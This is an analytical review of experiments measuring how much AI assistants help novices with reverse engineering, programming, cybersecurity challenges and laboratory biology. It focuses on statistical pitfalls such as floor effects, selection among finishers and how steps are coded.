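Short sessions do seem to have raised the novices' average rate. Over all their sessions, novices averaged 3.12 points and about 70 minutes, or 0.044 points a minute, but the average of their individual rates was apparently 0.06. These figures can differ this much only if people with shorter sessions tended to have higher rates.

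That could just mean that capable people finished sooner. *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, ranked the same 48 people by rate on each program. The top ten scored about four times as many points as the bottom ten on the server program, and about eight times as many on the file manager. The rate does identify people who understood more, at least at the extremes.

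But we can't tell whether AI helped novices understand more or only understand sooner, because the published results don't give scores and times separately for sessions with and without AI. An attacker without a deadline may care much more about how much they understand than how soon.

The programs may not have been equally difficult either. Experts averaged 5.38 points on the server program and 4.21 on the file manager, while novices averaged 3.79 and 2.46, respectively. Basque and colleagues found no significant difference in unaided scores (p = 0.68), but this doesn't establish that the programs were equally hard. According to the paper's text, 43 of 48 participants considered the programs similar in difficulty, but its table of responses shows 31 who agreed and 12 who disagreed.

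About 939 of the 1,517 requests to the AI concerned the server program. That program may have prompted more questions, or more people may have had AI for it by chance. If more novices had AI on the program with higher scores, part of their apparent gain came from the program rather than the AI. Everyone worked both with and without AI, so the researchers could have compared each person's scores under the two conditions while adjusting for the program. Instead, they treated the sessions as independent groups.

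A clear gain for inexperienced people shows that AI closed a gap only if, without AI, they did worse than experienced people. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026), a study of secure coding with Google's Gemini, people with and without security experience scored nearly the same without AI. With AI, those without security experience scored higher on average. Basque and colleagues' novices started behind the experts, so their experiment is more informative about whether AI can close a gap.

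### Familiar and unfamiliar code

Basque and colleagues compared the function names the AI gave with those people gave, to see what the AI was good at. They counted a name as correct if it meant the same as the original.

| Type of function | AI's accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Known algorithms (13 functions) | 85% | 66% |
| Other functions (37) | 57% | 65% |

The paper calls the difference on known algorithms significant but gives p = 0.4, far above its threshold of 0.05. This may be a misprint for 0.04. The difference on other functions was not significant (p = 0.82), so the results don't show that people were better at naming those.

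Schema theory predicts that a tool that recognises familiar code should help most where the code is conventional. The pattern in these results resembles that prediction, although Basque and colleagues don't relate them to the theory. A known algorithm is a standard procedure that programmers reuse, such as a method of sorting a list. An AI that names one gives a novice a shortcut that experts already have.

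With AI, experts were much faster on four functions that implemented common algorithms and much slower on two with custom logic. (The paper gives the improvement as "up to 2.4×" in one place and at least 248 per cent in another.) AI seems to have changed where experts spent their time without making them faster overall.

The scoring may have made this kind of help look more valuable than it was. Five of the 14 checkpoints across the two programs gave a point for mentioning a known algorithm. A novice could earn these points by copying the AI's label into the write-up, without knowing much about how the algorithm worked or why the program used it. Experts who would have recognised the algorithms anyway had fewer points to gain from the AI's labels. The novices' improvement could therefore be real but much narrower than "expert-level understanding" suggests.

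People named known algorithms no more accurately than other functions, which fits the schema account less well, because experts' stored patterns should have given them an advantage. This may be because the figures combine experts with novices, or because people mostly renamed functions they had already worked out. A simpler explanation for the AI's results is that known algorithms, which have public documentation and many published examples, probably appeared often in its training data.

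The naming results compare AI with people, so they can't show how much the names helped anyone. A more direct test would compare novices' gains on the checkpoints for known algorithms with their gains on the other checkpoints.

### Why a name may not bring understanding

Participants with AI had many more labels on the code, including names, comments and descriptions of data. Experts averaged 84 labels with AI and 54 without, and novices averaged 67 with AI and 41 without. Labels that people made themselves were associated with a higher understanding score (p = 0.01), but labels made by the AI were not (p = 0.34).

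Basque and colleagues suggest that people learn by choosing a name for a function, because they have to commit to an idea of what it does. When AI supplies the name, people can skip this step, so the name may not lead to chunking. Someone who reads "sort list" above a function may not have connected that label to the instructions below it.

The names people give functions may also result from understanding rather than cause it, because people who already understand a function are better able to name it. AI, however, can name a function whether or not anyone understands it.

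The AI's suggestions were of some use. In the 154 cases where people read an AI summary and then renamed the function themselves, they tended to have higher understanding rates. The summary may have given them an idea to check, although people who understood the summary were probably also more likely to act on it.

A randomised experiment provides stronger evidence that supplied names don't guarantee understanding. In *A Human Study of Automatically Generated Decompiler Annotations* (2025), Yang, Grandel and colleagues gave 40 students and professionals four pieces of decompiled code and asked two questions about each. For each piece, participants were randomly assigned to see either the ordinary decompiler's output or a version with names and data types suggested by DIRTY, a machine-learning tool. These suggestions did not significantly improve accuracy or speed.

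In one case, DIRTY's names seem to have misled people. The tool suggested sensible names for a function's inputs but attached two of them to the wrong inputs. Nearly half of the people who saw these names matched the inputs to the wrong purposes, while nearly everyone who saw the ordinary output matched them correctly (p = 0.011). People who answered correctly described checking how the code used each input, while those who answered incorrectly tended to rely on the names.

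Across the experiment, participants who answered incorrectly trusted DIRTY's suggested types more than those who answered correctly, yet participants generally preferred its variable names to the decompiler's. DIRTY is much more limited than a modern language model, which would produce fewer wrong labels. But a novice still needs some of the knowledge that a label was supposed to replace to notice when it is wrong.

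Longer explanations had uncertain effects too. In *REx86*, Lea, Ghawaly and colleagues (2025) gave students on a reverse-engineering course three hours to work out the purpose of a specially written program. Of the students given comments and a chatbot from a small language model, 31 per cent succeeded, compared with 53 per cent of those given the same help from a version trained further on low-level code and 33 per cent of those given no comments or chatbot.

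The differences in success were not significant, and only nine students worked without AI. Students with the specially trained model did rate it significantly higher for helping them understand individual lines. But Lea and colleagues had excluded 17 students who did poorly on earlier assignments, so their results provide little evidence about the people who knew least.

### False reports of flaws

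The button for finding security flaws did the most obvious harm in Basque and colleagues' experiment. Three participants reported a nonexistent flaw in the server program after the AI suggested it. They spent at least 231 per cent more time than average on the relevant functions. According to Basque and colleagues' slides for a talk about the experiment, all three also submitted an incorrect solution early.

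A person who follows a false lead can lose time on one function and still end the whole session sooner, because they think they have found the answer. Understanding rate would measure this badly, since the lost time lowers it but stopping early can raise it.

The slides report three detected hallucinations (false statements by the AI) in 1,517 replies, or less than 1 per cent. The real number may well be higher, because the researchers identified these cases from participants' write-ups. A participant who investigated a false report for half an hour and then dropped it might not have mentioned it.

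The paper found misunderstandings in 20 of 96 write-ups, but half of these came from people working without AI. It therefore doesn't support the claim that AI sent people after false leads in about 20 per cent of sessions, which appears in a summary published by EURECOM, a French research institution involved in the work.

People who used the flaw-finding button more often tended to have lower understanding scores (a correlation of −0.35). The button may have misled them, or people who were already confused may have pressed it more. Participants pressed it only 34 times, so the correlation probably depends on a few users.

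### Knowing what to ask

Among participants with AI, the ten with the highest understanding rates and the ten with the lowest made similar numbers of requests, averaging 29 and 37. They differed more in requests per function, which averaged 1.71 for the top ten and 3.43 for the bottom ten. The bottom ten also asked about longer functions roughly twice as often, and summaries of those functions may be less reliable or leave out more.

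Nine of the top ten typically made all their requests about a function the first time they looked at it. Basque and colleagues conclude that AI is most useful at the beginning, which fits RAND's finding of "onboarding" uplift. But repeated requests may be a sign of difficulty, since someone who understands a function after the first answer has no reason to ask again. In that case, telling novices to ask only once wouldn't help them.

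The AI also seems to have given novices little help in deciding what to ignore. Novices kept returning to one long function that nobody needed to understand to solve the challenge, and Basque and colleagues attribute the time experts saved there to their skill. A button that summarises the current function doesn't show a novice that the function can be skipped. The experts in Mantovani and colleagues' study similarly dismissed irrelevant blocks of code at a glance.

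People who had often used AI for reverse engineering made fewer requests than others, but their rate of understanding programs wasn't significantly different. In the live competition in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, by contrast, experts wrote more detailed and effective prompts, while novices' poor prompts led to errors and failures.

The difference may come from the buttons, which sent prompts the researchers had written. Only 75 of the 1,517 requests went through the chat box, so the novices rarely had to describe a problem to the AI. They might have gained less from an ordinary chatbot. When people used the chat box, they most often asked for background or for help with a problem that didn't fit any of the buttons.

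### Borrowing knowledge or learning it

To find out whether AI gives people lasting knowledge, researchers have to test them without it after they have used it. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025) did this with 58 people who identified phishing messages or signs of network intrusion. Participants made fewer errors with AI, and the study found a learning effect when they later worked without it. But they may have improved through practice, and the result may not carry over to a task as different as understanding a program without its source code.

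Basque and colleagues' participants worked on their two programs in random order. If AI had taught them something general, those who had AI for the first program should have done better on the second than those who started without it. The researchers didn't look for this effect. They assumed the programs were different enough that experience with one wouldn't affect performance on the other.

An attacker may not need to learn anything if the AI can do the work. Doria and colleagues gave the same two programs to nine newer models, which worked as agents and used the decompiler without human help. Each model attempted each program five times. Another AI model graded the write-ups against the seven checkpoints, and it agreed with the human consensus on 94.5 per cent of a sample of 200 judgements.

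| Person or model | Server program (out of 7) | File manager (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Middle 28 people | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Bottom ten people | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |

Doria and colleagues used the kind of test that the earlier claim about novices lacked. They set one point as the largest acceptable shortfall, then tested whether they could rule out a larger one. They could rule it out on both programs for GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3. These models took about 11 minutes per program, while the top people averaged 75 minutes on the server program and 47 on the file manager.

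The comparison with people is imperfect because the ranking covers all 48 participants on both programs, so some of the human results come from sessions in which people had access to AI. The programs' source code was also public before some models finished training, so their training data may include it.

The successful agents didn't work like human experts. When the top people viewed a function in the server program, they had already seen it about 86 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for the agents. The agents jumped around the program and collected most of its code. A novice who copied them wouldn't simply be learning a human expert's method.

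With one of these agents, a novice could submit an excellent write-up without understanding the program. Basque and colleagues' scoring would count that write-up as a large improvement in the novice's understanding, even though the novice might only have passed on the agent's answer. Doria and colleagues did not test novices with these agents, so it is unknown how often novices would notice a wrong answer.

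## Does AI help novices recover from errors?

A wrong answer from an AI does little harm to a person who notices it and can fix it. AI does seem to help novices finish programs when errors would otherwise have stopped them, but mostly by preventing or fixing the errors itself. People who let it do this may get no better at fixing errors, and some finish without realising how little they understand. Almost all the direct evidence comes from ordinary programming, because trials of offensive tasks have mostly reported how far people got, not how they dealt with failures.

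### Three effects AI can have on an error

AI can repair an error itself, or write code that never contains it. It can help a person repair the error, for example by explaining an obscure message and leaving the fix to them. It can also hide the error by producing output that looks right or by assuring the person that faulty output is correct.

A simple model shows why the difference matters. Suppose a first attempt works with probability *a*. If it fails, the person notices with probability *n*, and once they have noticed, they repair it with probability *r*. If there is time for only one repair, then:

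chance of finishing = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *n* × *r*

In the invented figures below, a chatbot makes a novice's first attempt at an easy task much more likely to work. But it also halves the chance that the novice notices a failure, because the chatbot's code looks plausible.

| Task | AI? | *a* | *n* | *r* | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | No | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 36% |
| Easy | Yes | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 64% |
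| Hard | No | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 28% |
| Hard | Yes | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 19% |

On the easy task, the hidden errors do little harm because the chatbot's code usually works. On the hard task, the chatbot's first attempts are no better than the novice's own, so its only effect is to hide failures. A study that used only the easy task would find a large uplift and miss the harm on the hard task.

### Preventing and repairing errors

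*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, January 2026) reports an experiment with 52 developers who completed two short tasks using Trio, a Python library for running several jobs at once. None had used Trio before, but 48 had been coding for at least four years, so most were novices only at the library. Everyone could search the web. A random half also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete solution.

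People with the assistant encountered a median of one error, compared with three for people without it. Ten of the 12 people who finished both tasks without an error had the assistant. Everyone with the assistant finished the second task within the 35 minutes allowed, while four of the 26 people without it did not. The average time didn't differ significantly between the groups, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes on their questions to the assistant.

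In a pilot with 20 other people, those with AI were significantly faster, and 90 per cent of them finished both tasks, compared with 60 per cent of those without it. Shen and Tamkin saw in the screen recordings that people without AI struggled with basic Python syntax unrelated to Trio, so they added syntax hints for the main experiment. Much of the AI's advantage in the pilot may therefore have come from fixing routine errors, which a few written hints could also prevent.

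Results from complete beginners are similar. In *ChatGPT in Introductory Programming* (2025), students with ChatGPT wrote better code than those without it, even after the two groups swapped conditions. The students with ChatGPT also finished the first set of lab tasks much faster.

People who avoid errors also get less practice at repairing them. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. Yao looked for a pattern consistent with AI use: more solutions accepted on the first attempt, fewer attempts per problem and fewer rapid retries while debugging. The site doesn't record who used AI, and a programmer who has become more skilled might show the same pattern. Yao points out that two programmers can produce the same AI-assisted work but differ in how much skill they have gained.

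### Do people get better at repairing errors?

After the Trio tasks, Shen and Tamkin gave all participants a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 than those who had not (p = 0.010). This is about 15 per cent of the total, though the paper gives 17. The gap was largest on questions about debugging and smallest on those about reading code.

Shen and Tamkin suggest that people without AI became better at debugging because they had to deal with more errors. Some of those errors were hard to resolve without understanding how Trio works. This is plausible, but the comparison between types of question was exploratory rather than planned in advance.

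Within the AI group, scores varied greatly with how people used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Mean time | Mean quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for code, then asked how it worked | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code and pasted it in | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then left the coding to AI | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
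| Repeatedly asked AI to debug or check code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The four people who relied on the assistant for debugging were the slowest and learned the least. The seven who asked only about concepts ran into many errors and resolved them on their own. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and people who understand little have more reason to keep asking for fixes. The groups are also far too small for their exact scores to mean much.

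*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) found a similar drawback outside programming. People solved logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask an AI for help. Those who asked did worse once the help was gone, and their assisted results overestimated what they could then do alone.

An attacker can normally keep using the AI, so poor debugging skill hinders them only when the AI can't fix an error or refuses to try. It is therefore more relevant for an uplift study to test whether people can fix errors, including the AI's own, while they still have access to it.

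Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues studied this in an introductory C course at the University of Auckland (*When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, 2026). The 917 students wrote prompts for GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and the course software ran the code it produced against hidden tests. If the code failed, students saw it along with the failed test. If it passed, the software usually planted a small bug, such as a counter that went up by 2 instead of 1, and showed them the faulty version. Students could edit the code or send another prompt.

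| First faulty code in a session | Students' next step succeeded | When they edited the code | When they sent a new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bug | 90% | 92% | 88% |
| AI's own failure | 51% | 63% | 43% |

Novices who edited the code could nearly always repair a program that was almost right. The median repair of a planted bug changed four characters, compared with 24 for the AI's own failures. Pădurean and colleagues warn that planted bugs may not be inherently easier to fix, because students saw one only after the AI had solved the problem, while the AI's own failures more often came from harder problems or unclear prompts. The 88 per cent also partly reflects the model's ability, since a new prompt counted as a success if the model's code worked before the software planted another bug.

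All the students had AI, so the results don't show how much it helped. They had tests to reveal each failure and a warning that the code was likely to contain mistakes, so they had to locate and repair faults but hardly needed to notice them. The programmers in Vessey's debugging study were in much the same position.

AI can also make errors harder to fix. *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (Huang, Mustafin and colleagues, 2025) summarises an earlier study by Vaithilingam and colleagues of GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code as a person types. Copilot users were less successful at completing tasks accurately than people using an ordinary code-completion tool. The Copilot users liked the starting code it gave them, but it sometimes led to "debugging rabbit holes".

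The sample was small, and the programs were in Eiffel, which the models had probably seen much less of than Python. Still, some people couldn't get a good repair from the AI even though the prover could expose bad ones, which suggests that noticing a failure doesn't help much if every suggested repair is wrong.

### Finishing without understanding

Prather, Reeves and colleagues (2024), in *The Widening Gap*, watched 21 students in a first programming course use ChatGPT and Copilot. The study predates today's agents, but it is still one of the most detailed observations of how beginners go wrong with AI. Each student had 35 minutes to write a C++ program that reads a list of numbers and reports whether more of them are positive or negative. The researchers recorded the students' eye movements and asked them to think aloud.

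Twenty of the 21 participants finished. Eleven had no particular difficulty, and some of them finished very quickly, one in only five minutes. These eleven tended to know what they wanted to write and could ignore suggestions that didn't fit. The other ten struggled, and accepted 34 per cent of Copilot's suggestions on average, compared with about 25 per cent for the eleven.

In some cases the AI created or concealed the error. Copilot suggested a separate variable for each of several numbers, which led one student to assume there would always be four numbers. The resulting program passed one of 25 tests. ChatGPT told another student that their code looked correct when it was still miscounting. A third student misread the task and began sorting odd numbers from even ones, and Copilot completed most of the wrong program.

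Nine of the ten who struggled eventually produced a working program, so the errors in their code didn't go unnoticed. But in the researchers' judgement, most of them didn't realize how little they had understood. One described using ChatGPT as a personal tutor, but copied its code and had to ask a researcher how a loop stops.

Prather and others had given the same problem to 31 students before these tools existed. Eleven didn't finish, and all eleven knew that they couldn't solve it. With AI, more students succeeded, but the weaker ones no longer learned from failure that the problem was beyond their ability. The students came from different classes, and nobody assigned them to work with or without AI, so the difference in completion isn't a reliable estimate of uplift. Prather and colleagues also inferred that students were overconfident from what they said and did, and didn't test their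 understanding afterwards.

A study that recorded only completion would count many of the nine participants as successes for AI, which would be fair for that one task. On an attack chain, the same people might complete an early step without understanding it and then be unable to explain why a later step fails.

### Experienced developers

People with much more skill can also misjudge what AI does for them. In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a trial with 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. METR collected 246 real tasks from them and decided at random whether they could use AI for each one (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*).

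Tasks took 19 per cent longer when developers could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20 per cent. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. They spent 9 per cent of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output.

These developers seem to have caught many of the AI's mistakes, but catching them took a lot of time. A novice who accepted more of the same code might finish sooner and leave more errors in it. The trial included no novices, and Becker and colleagues caution that AI may be much more useful to people working on unfamiliar code.

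The slowdown estimate is also out of date. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated that ten of the original developers took 18 per cent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. For 47 new developers, the estimate was 4 per cent less time, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more.

METR considers even these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One participant finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made it harder to recruit developers who were reluctant to work without AI.

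Later evidence suggests that some engineers now gain a great deal from AI. The research group Epoch AI examined contributions to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On a small but growing share of the days when an individual contributed, that person's work would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. Other AI models estimated these times, and the contributors were not typical programmers.

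### Agents that correct their own work

Early chatbots left much of the error recovery to the user, who had to run the code, notice a failure, report it and try the next suggestion. An AI agent can do all of this itself. Becker and colleagues describe an agent, available in 2025 to the developers in their study, that could search and edit files, run commands and keep debugging a program without constant input.

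In the simple model above, *n* and *r* now describe the agent, and it can make more than one repair. Suppose it keeps going until it believes it has succeeded, and each attempt is independent of the last. Its chance of recovering from a failed first attempt is then:

*n* × *r* / (1 − *n* + *n* × *r*)

Suppose each repair has a 25 per cent chance of working (*r* = 0.25). With one repair, raising the chance of noticing a failure (*n*) from 0.8 to 0.99 increases the chance of recovery only from 20 to 25 per cent. With unlimited repairs, the same change raises it from 50 to 96 per cent. An agent that is bad at repairing errors can therefore still succeed by trying repeatedly, provided it can tell when it has failed.

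An error is easy to notice when it causes an error message or a failed test. It is harder to notice when a program runs smoothly but does the wrong thing, as the odd-and-even program did. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) concludes from a survey of 331 Microsoft developers that AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work. If so, the person still has to notice the remaining errors, and may be less equipped to do so than someone who wrote the code themselves.

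An agent's attempts also aren't really independent, since it may keep pursuing an approach that can't work. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* describes a case study in which this may have happened. An undergraduate with about six years of experience in systems work, but none in hacking, used an agent framework on five challenges from Austria's national cybersecurity competition. The agent ran mainly on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 3.7. For comparison, the researchers surveyed 29 people who had tried the competition's challenges, and between 4 and 18 of them answered about each challenge.

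| Challenge | Student's attempts | Others' mean | Student's hours | Others' mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program exploitation (beginner) | 19 | 4.4 | 7 | 1.8 |
| Web (easy) | 5 | 1.7 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Miscellaneous (easy) | 5 | 2.7 | 1 | 2.3 |
| Cryptography (medium) | 20 | 2.3 | 10, unsolved | 3.3 |
| Reverse engineering (hard) | 10 | 5.0 | 4 | 7.7 |

The student solved four of the five challenges, trying many approaches for 12 to 30 minutes each. The study presents this rapid exploration as a possible way to learn strategy. It could also be tinkering, if the student moved on without learning why each attempt failed. Expert debuggers also drop bad explanations readily, so the number of attempts can't show which it was. On the beginner challenge, the framework couldn't use a debugging tool properly, and the student had to do part of the work by hand. She reported relying on the AI more when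 she ran into repeated obstacles.

One case can show that a result is possible, but not that AI caused it or that it is typical. Nobody knows how many of the challenges this student would have solved alone. She had useful technical experience, had practised with the framework on other challenges, and was one of the study's two authors. The researchers ran no significance tests because one person can't represent a population.

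At a much larger scale, CyLab Academy found signs that AI was helping novices get past difficulties in picoCTF, its annual student competition, which drew 14,286 participants in 2026. The solve rate on hard challenges had been 5 to 7 per cent in earlier years but rose above 18 per cent in 2026, when nearly half of active first-time participants solved at least one. CyLab considers AI the most plausible main cause, though it couldn't observe which tools people used.

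Some participants had lost track of what their agents were doing. In the logs, answers arrived faster and in greater numbers than a person could plausibly have checked. Several people told CyLab Academy that their agents had found made-up flags on outside websites and submitted them as real. Some were contesting a disqualification, and others wanted CyLab to get the false flags taken down.

These participants weren't checking what their agents had found or where it came from, even though a capture-the-flag platform rejects wrong answers, which should make failure easy to notice. An agent that can recover from a rejected answer can still do harm by submitting it, which in this case could include disqualification. CyLab Academy describes the finding as preliminary and can't say how common the problem was. People whose agents succeeded had no reason to write in, and some whose agents failed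 may never have found out why.

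## How can a study tell which bottleneck AI removed?

A completion rate can show that AI helped novices, but not what had been holding them back. To find that out, researchers have to look inside the task, and published studies do this in several ways:

| Measure | What it can locate | What it can't locate |
|---|---|---|
| Completion of the whole task | Nothing within the task, only a change in the final result | Which step changed |
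| Intermediate steps | Where people stop | Why they stop there |
| Time | Where people are slow, if researchers time each step | Effects on people who never finish, unless the analysis includes them |
| Scored explanations | Which parts of a problem a person can describe | Whether the person worked them out or copied them from AI |
| Logs of behaviour | What people tried, what AI advised and what they did next | What people were thinking |

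### The limits of completion rates

Suppose a person must complete five steps in order to finish a task, and everyone has an independent 50 per cent chance of completing each step they attempt. Then 0.5⁵ of people finish, or 3.1 per cent. If AI makes success at one step certain and changes nothing else, 0.5⁴ finish, or 6.3 per cent, so about 94 per cent of people still fail even though AI has completely removed a bottleneck.

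In a trial with 78 people per group, about two would finish without AI and five with it. Even if AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in either direction about 44 per cent of the time. Researchers would need roughly 700 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. Even then, they couldn't tell which of the five steps AI had removed, because the completion rate would be the same whichever it was.

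Counting the people who complete each step is much more informative. If AI removes the third step, the expected numbers are:

| Step | Complete it without AI | Complete it with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | 39 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 |
| 4 | 5 | 10 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 |

Of the 20 people in each group who reach the third step, 10 get past it without AI and all 20 do with AI. Chance would very rarely produce a difference that large, so a trial far too small to detect AI's effect on completion could still identify the third step as the bottleneck AI removed.

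Long tasks are especially prone to floor effects, because almost nobody gets through every step. The AI Security Institute's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes tests of AI agents on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. If someone had one try at each step and a 90 per cent chance of passing it, they would complete 7 steps about 48 per cent of the time and 32 steps about 3 per cent.

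*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the research nonprofit Active Site's summary of its own laboratory trial, explains that when so few people finish, one or two lucky participants can swing the result. Differences were easier to detect on parts of the task that about half the participants completed. This pattern holds when AI multiplies people's odds of success. To detect a doubling of the odds, a trial needs about 130 people per group if half succeed without AI, but about 510 if only 5 per cent do. A rise of ten percentage points would be easier to detect when almost nobody succeeds without AI, but AI is unlikely to produce a rise that large there if people still have several other hard steps to pass.

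A floor effect depends on the tools as well as the task. If novices had the agents that Sperisen and colleagues tested, a trial using the challenges from Aguirre and colleagues might have a ceiling effect instead, with nearly everyone in the AI group finishing.

### When some people are better at every step

Someone who does well at one step is likely to do well at others, so success at different steps is rarely independent. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues allowed for this when they planned Active Site's trial (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). Pilot simulations put the success rates of people without AI at 53, 58.5 and 42 per cent on the three core tasks. If success on each task were independent, 13.0 per cent of people would complete all three.

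The researchers instead assumed a correlation of 0.40 between success on the first of these tasks and success on the last. The chance of completing both is then:

0.53 × 0.42 + 0.40 × √(0.53 × 0.47 × 0.42 × 0.58) = 0.321

Multiplying this by 0.585 for the other task gives 18.8 per cent. The individual rates haven't changed, but the successes are more concentrated in the same people, so more people complete all the tasks.

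In the five-step example, suppose that half the participants are strong, with an 80 per cent chance at each step, and half are weak, with a 20 per cent chance. The average is still 50 per cent, but 16.4 per cent finish without AI and 20.6 per cent finish if AI makes one step certain. AI increases the number of finishers in both groups, but the total rises by only a quarter instead of doubling. The strong participants would probably have passed that step anyway, and the weak ones still have to pass the other four.

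In the extreme case, half of the participants pass every step and the other half fail every step. Removing one step then helps no one else finish, because everyone who failed it also fails the others. A trial can therefore find no uplift in completion even though AI has removed a real bottleneck.

### People who reach a late step

Differences between people also make it misleading to compare only those who reach a given step. In the same example, suppose AI makes the first step certain and has no effect on the rest. The success rates among people who reach each step are:

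| Step | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | 68% | 50% |
| 3 | 76% | 68% |
| 4 | 79% | 76% |
| 5 | 80% | 79% |

AI has no effect on the second step, but it appears to make people worse at it because more weak participants get that far. Without AI, the first step stops most of the weak participants, so four out of five people who reach the second step are strong. With AI, everyone reaches it. The later steps also look easier than the first without AI, although all the steps are equally hard for any one person.

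Researchers can avoid this bias by counting everyone assigned to each group, including people who never reached the step. The AI group is then ahead at every step, with 100 per cent against 50 at the first, 50 against 34 at the second, and so on down to 21 against 16 at the last. This comparison is fair, but it doesn't show where AI helped, and a reader could easily conclude that it helped at every step when it helped only at the first.

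A study can also let people attempt the parts of a task separately. Hong and colleagues did this to some extent, so failing one core task didn't always prevent a person from trying another. But one task opened only to people who had succeeded at an earlier one, the researchers released tasks at different times, and participants chose which to work on. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore can't cleanly separate AI's effect on a single task from the effects of timing, difficulty and who attempted it.

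### Speed among finishers

Comparing completion times only among people who finish creates a similar problem, because AI can change who finishes. Suppose a trial has ten people per group and an eight-hour limit. Without AI, two people finish, after 3 and 5 hours. With AI, two comparable people finish after 2 and 4 hours, and four others who would have failed without it finish after 6, 6, 7 and 7 hours. The average time among finishers rises from 4 hours to 5.3, so AI appears to slow people down even though it made two people faster, enabled four more to finish and harmed nobody.

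The error can also make AI look more helpful than it is. If AI misled the slower participants and they gave up, the remaining finishers would be faster on average even if AI hadn't helped any of them. The 2.2-fold speedup that Aguirre and colleagues found among novices who completed a challenge could therefore be too high or too low.

A standard solution from medical research is a Kaplan–Meier curve, which plots the share of the whole group that has finished by each point in time. Researchers can then calculate the average time, counting anyone who hasn't finished by the end as having used all the available time. In the invented trial, this average falls from 7.2 hours without AI to 6.4 hours with it, which correctly shows a benefit.

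Hong and colleagues used this method. On one core task, the average time was about 33 days with AI and 39 without it, over a period of about 53 days (p = 0.02). They found no significant difference on the other two core tasks. Because participants could work on several tasks at once, the researchers treat these times as a sign of general efficiency rather than speed on a single task.

The method assumes that people who leave early would have been as likely to succeed as those who stay. If they leave because they are stuck, this assumption overestimates their chances, and it will bias the comparison if AI affects who gets stuck.

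### Better progress, but no more finishers

The trial took place between June and August 2025. The 153 novices had 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory, with no instruction in how to do the tasks. Researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the web, and the other 76 to use only the web.

Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6 per cent). Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 40.4 per cent with AI and 18.8 per cent without it. They calculated that, with so few people finishing, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The completion result is therefore some evidence against a very large effect, but it can't rule out a moderate one.

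Results for the intermediate steps looked more favourable to AI. Hong and colleagues divided four tasks into steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the comparison group on 21 of the 22 steps they monitored. The exception was the final step of a core task. METR (2026), in an article by one of the trial's authors, describes the result as signs that AI helped with individual steps, without a significant effect from start to finish.

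This is weaker evidence for AI than 21 separate successes would be, because anyone who completes a late step has also completed the earlier ones, so a lead at the start of a task tends to persist. In the five-step example, AI helps only with the first step, yet the AI group is ahead at all five. In the trial, the first step of each task was only to report having started it, so some of the lead may reflect willingness to begin.

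Hong and colleagues also used a statistical model to estimate how far people got. In simplified form, for each task:

log odds of getting beyond step *k* = *aₖ* + *b* × AI

Here AI equals 1 for people who had it and 0 for everyone else. Each step has its own constant, *aₖ*, but *b* is the same for the whole task, so the model assumes that AI multiplies the odds of getting past every point by the same amount. It can estimate whether people got further with AI, but not which step AI made easier. The researchers estimated an 81 to 96 per cent probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

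AI probably helped these novices make progress, but the results don't show whether it removed an early bottleneck, helped a little throughout, or mainly encouraged people to start.

### How one coding decision moved the bottleneck

Step-by-step results also depend on coding, here meaning how researchers decide whether each person has passed a step. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, November 2026) is a reanalysis of one core task by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND. To complete it, participants had to choose the right materials from a list and then use them successfully in hands-on work.

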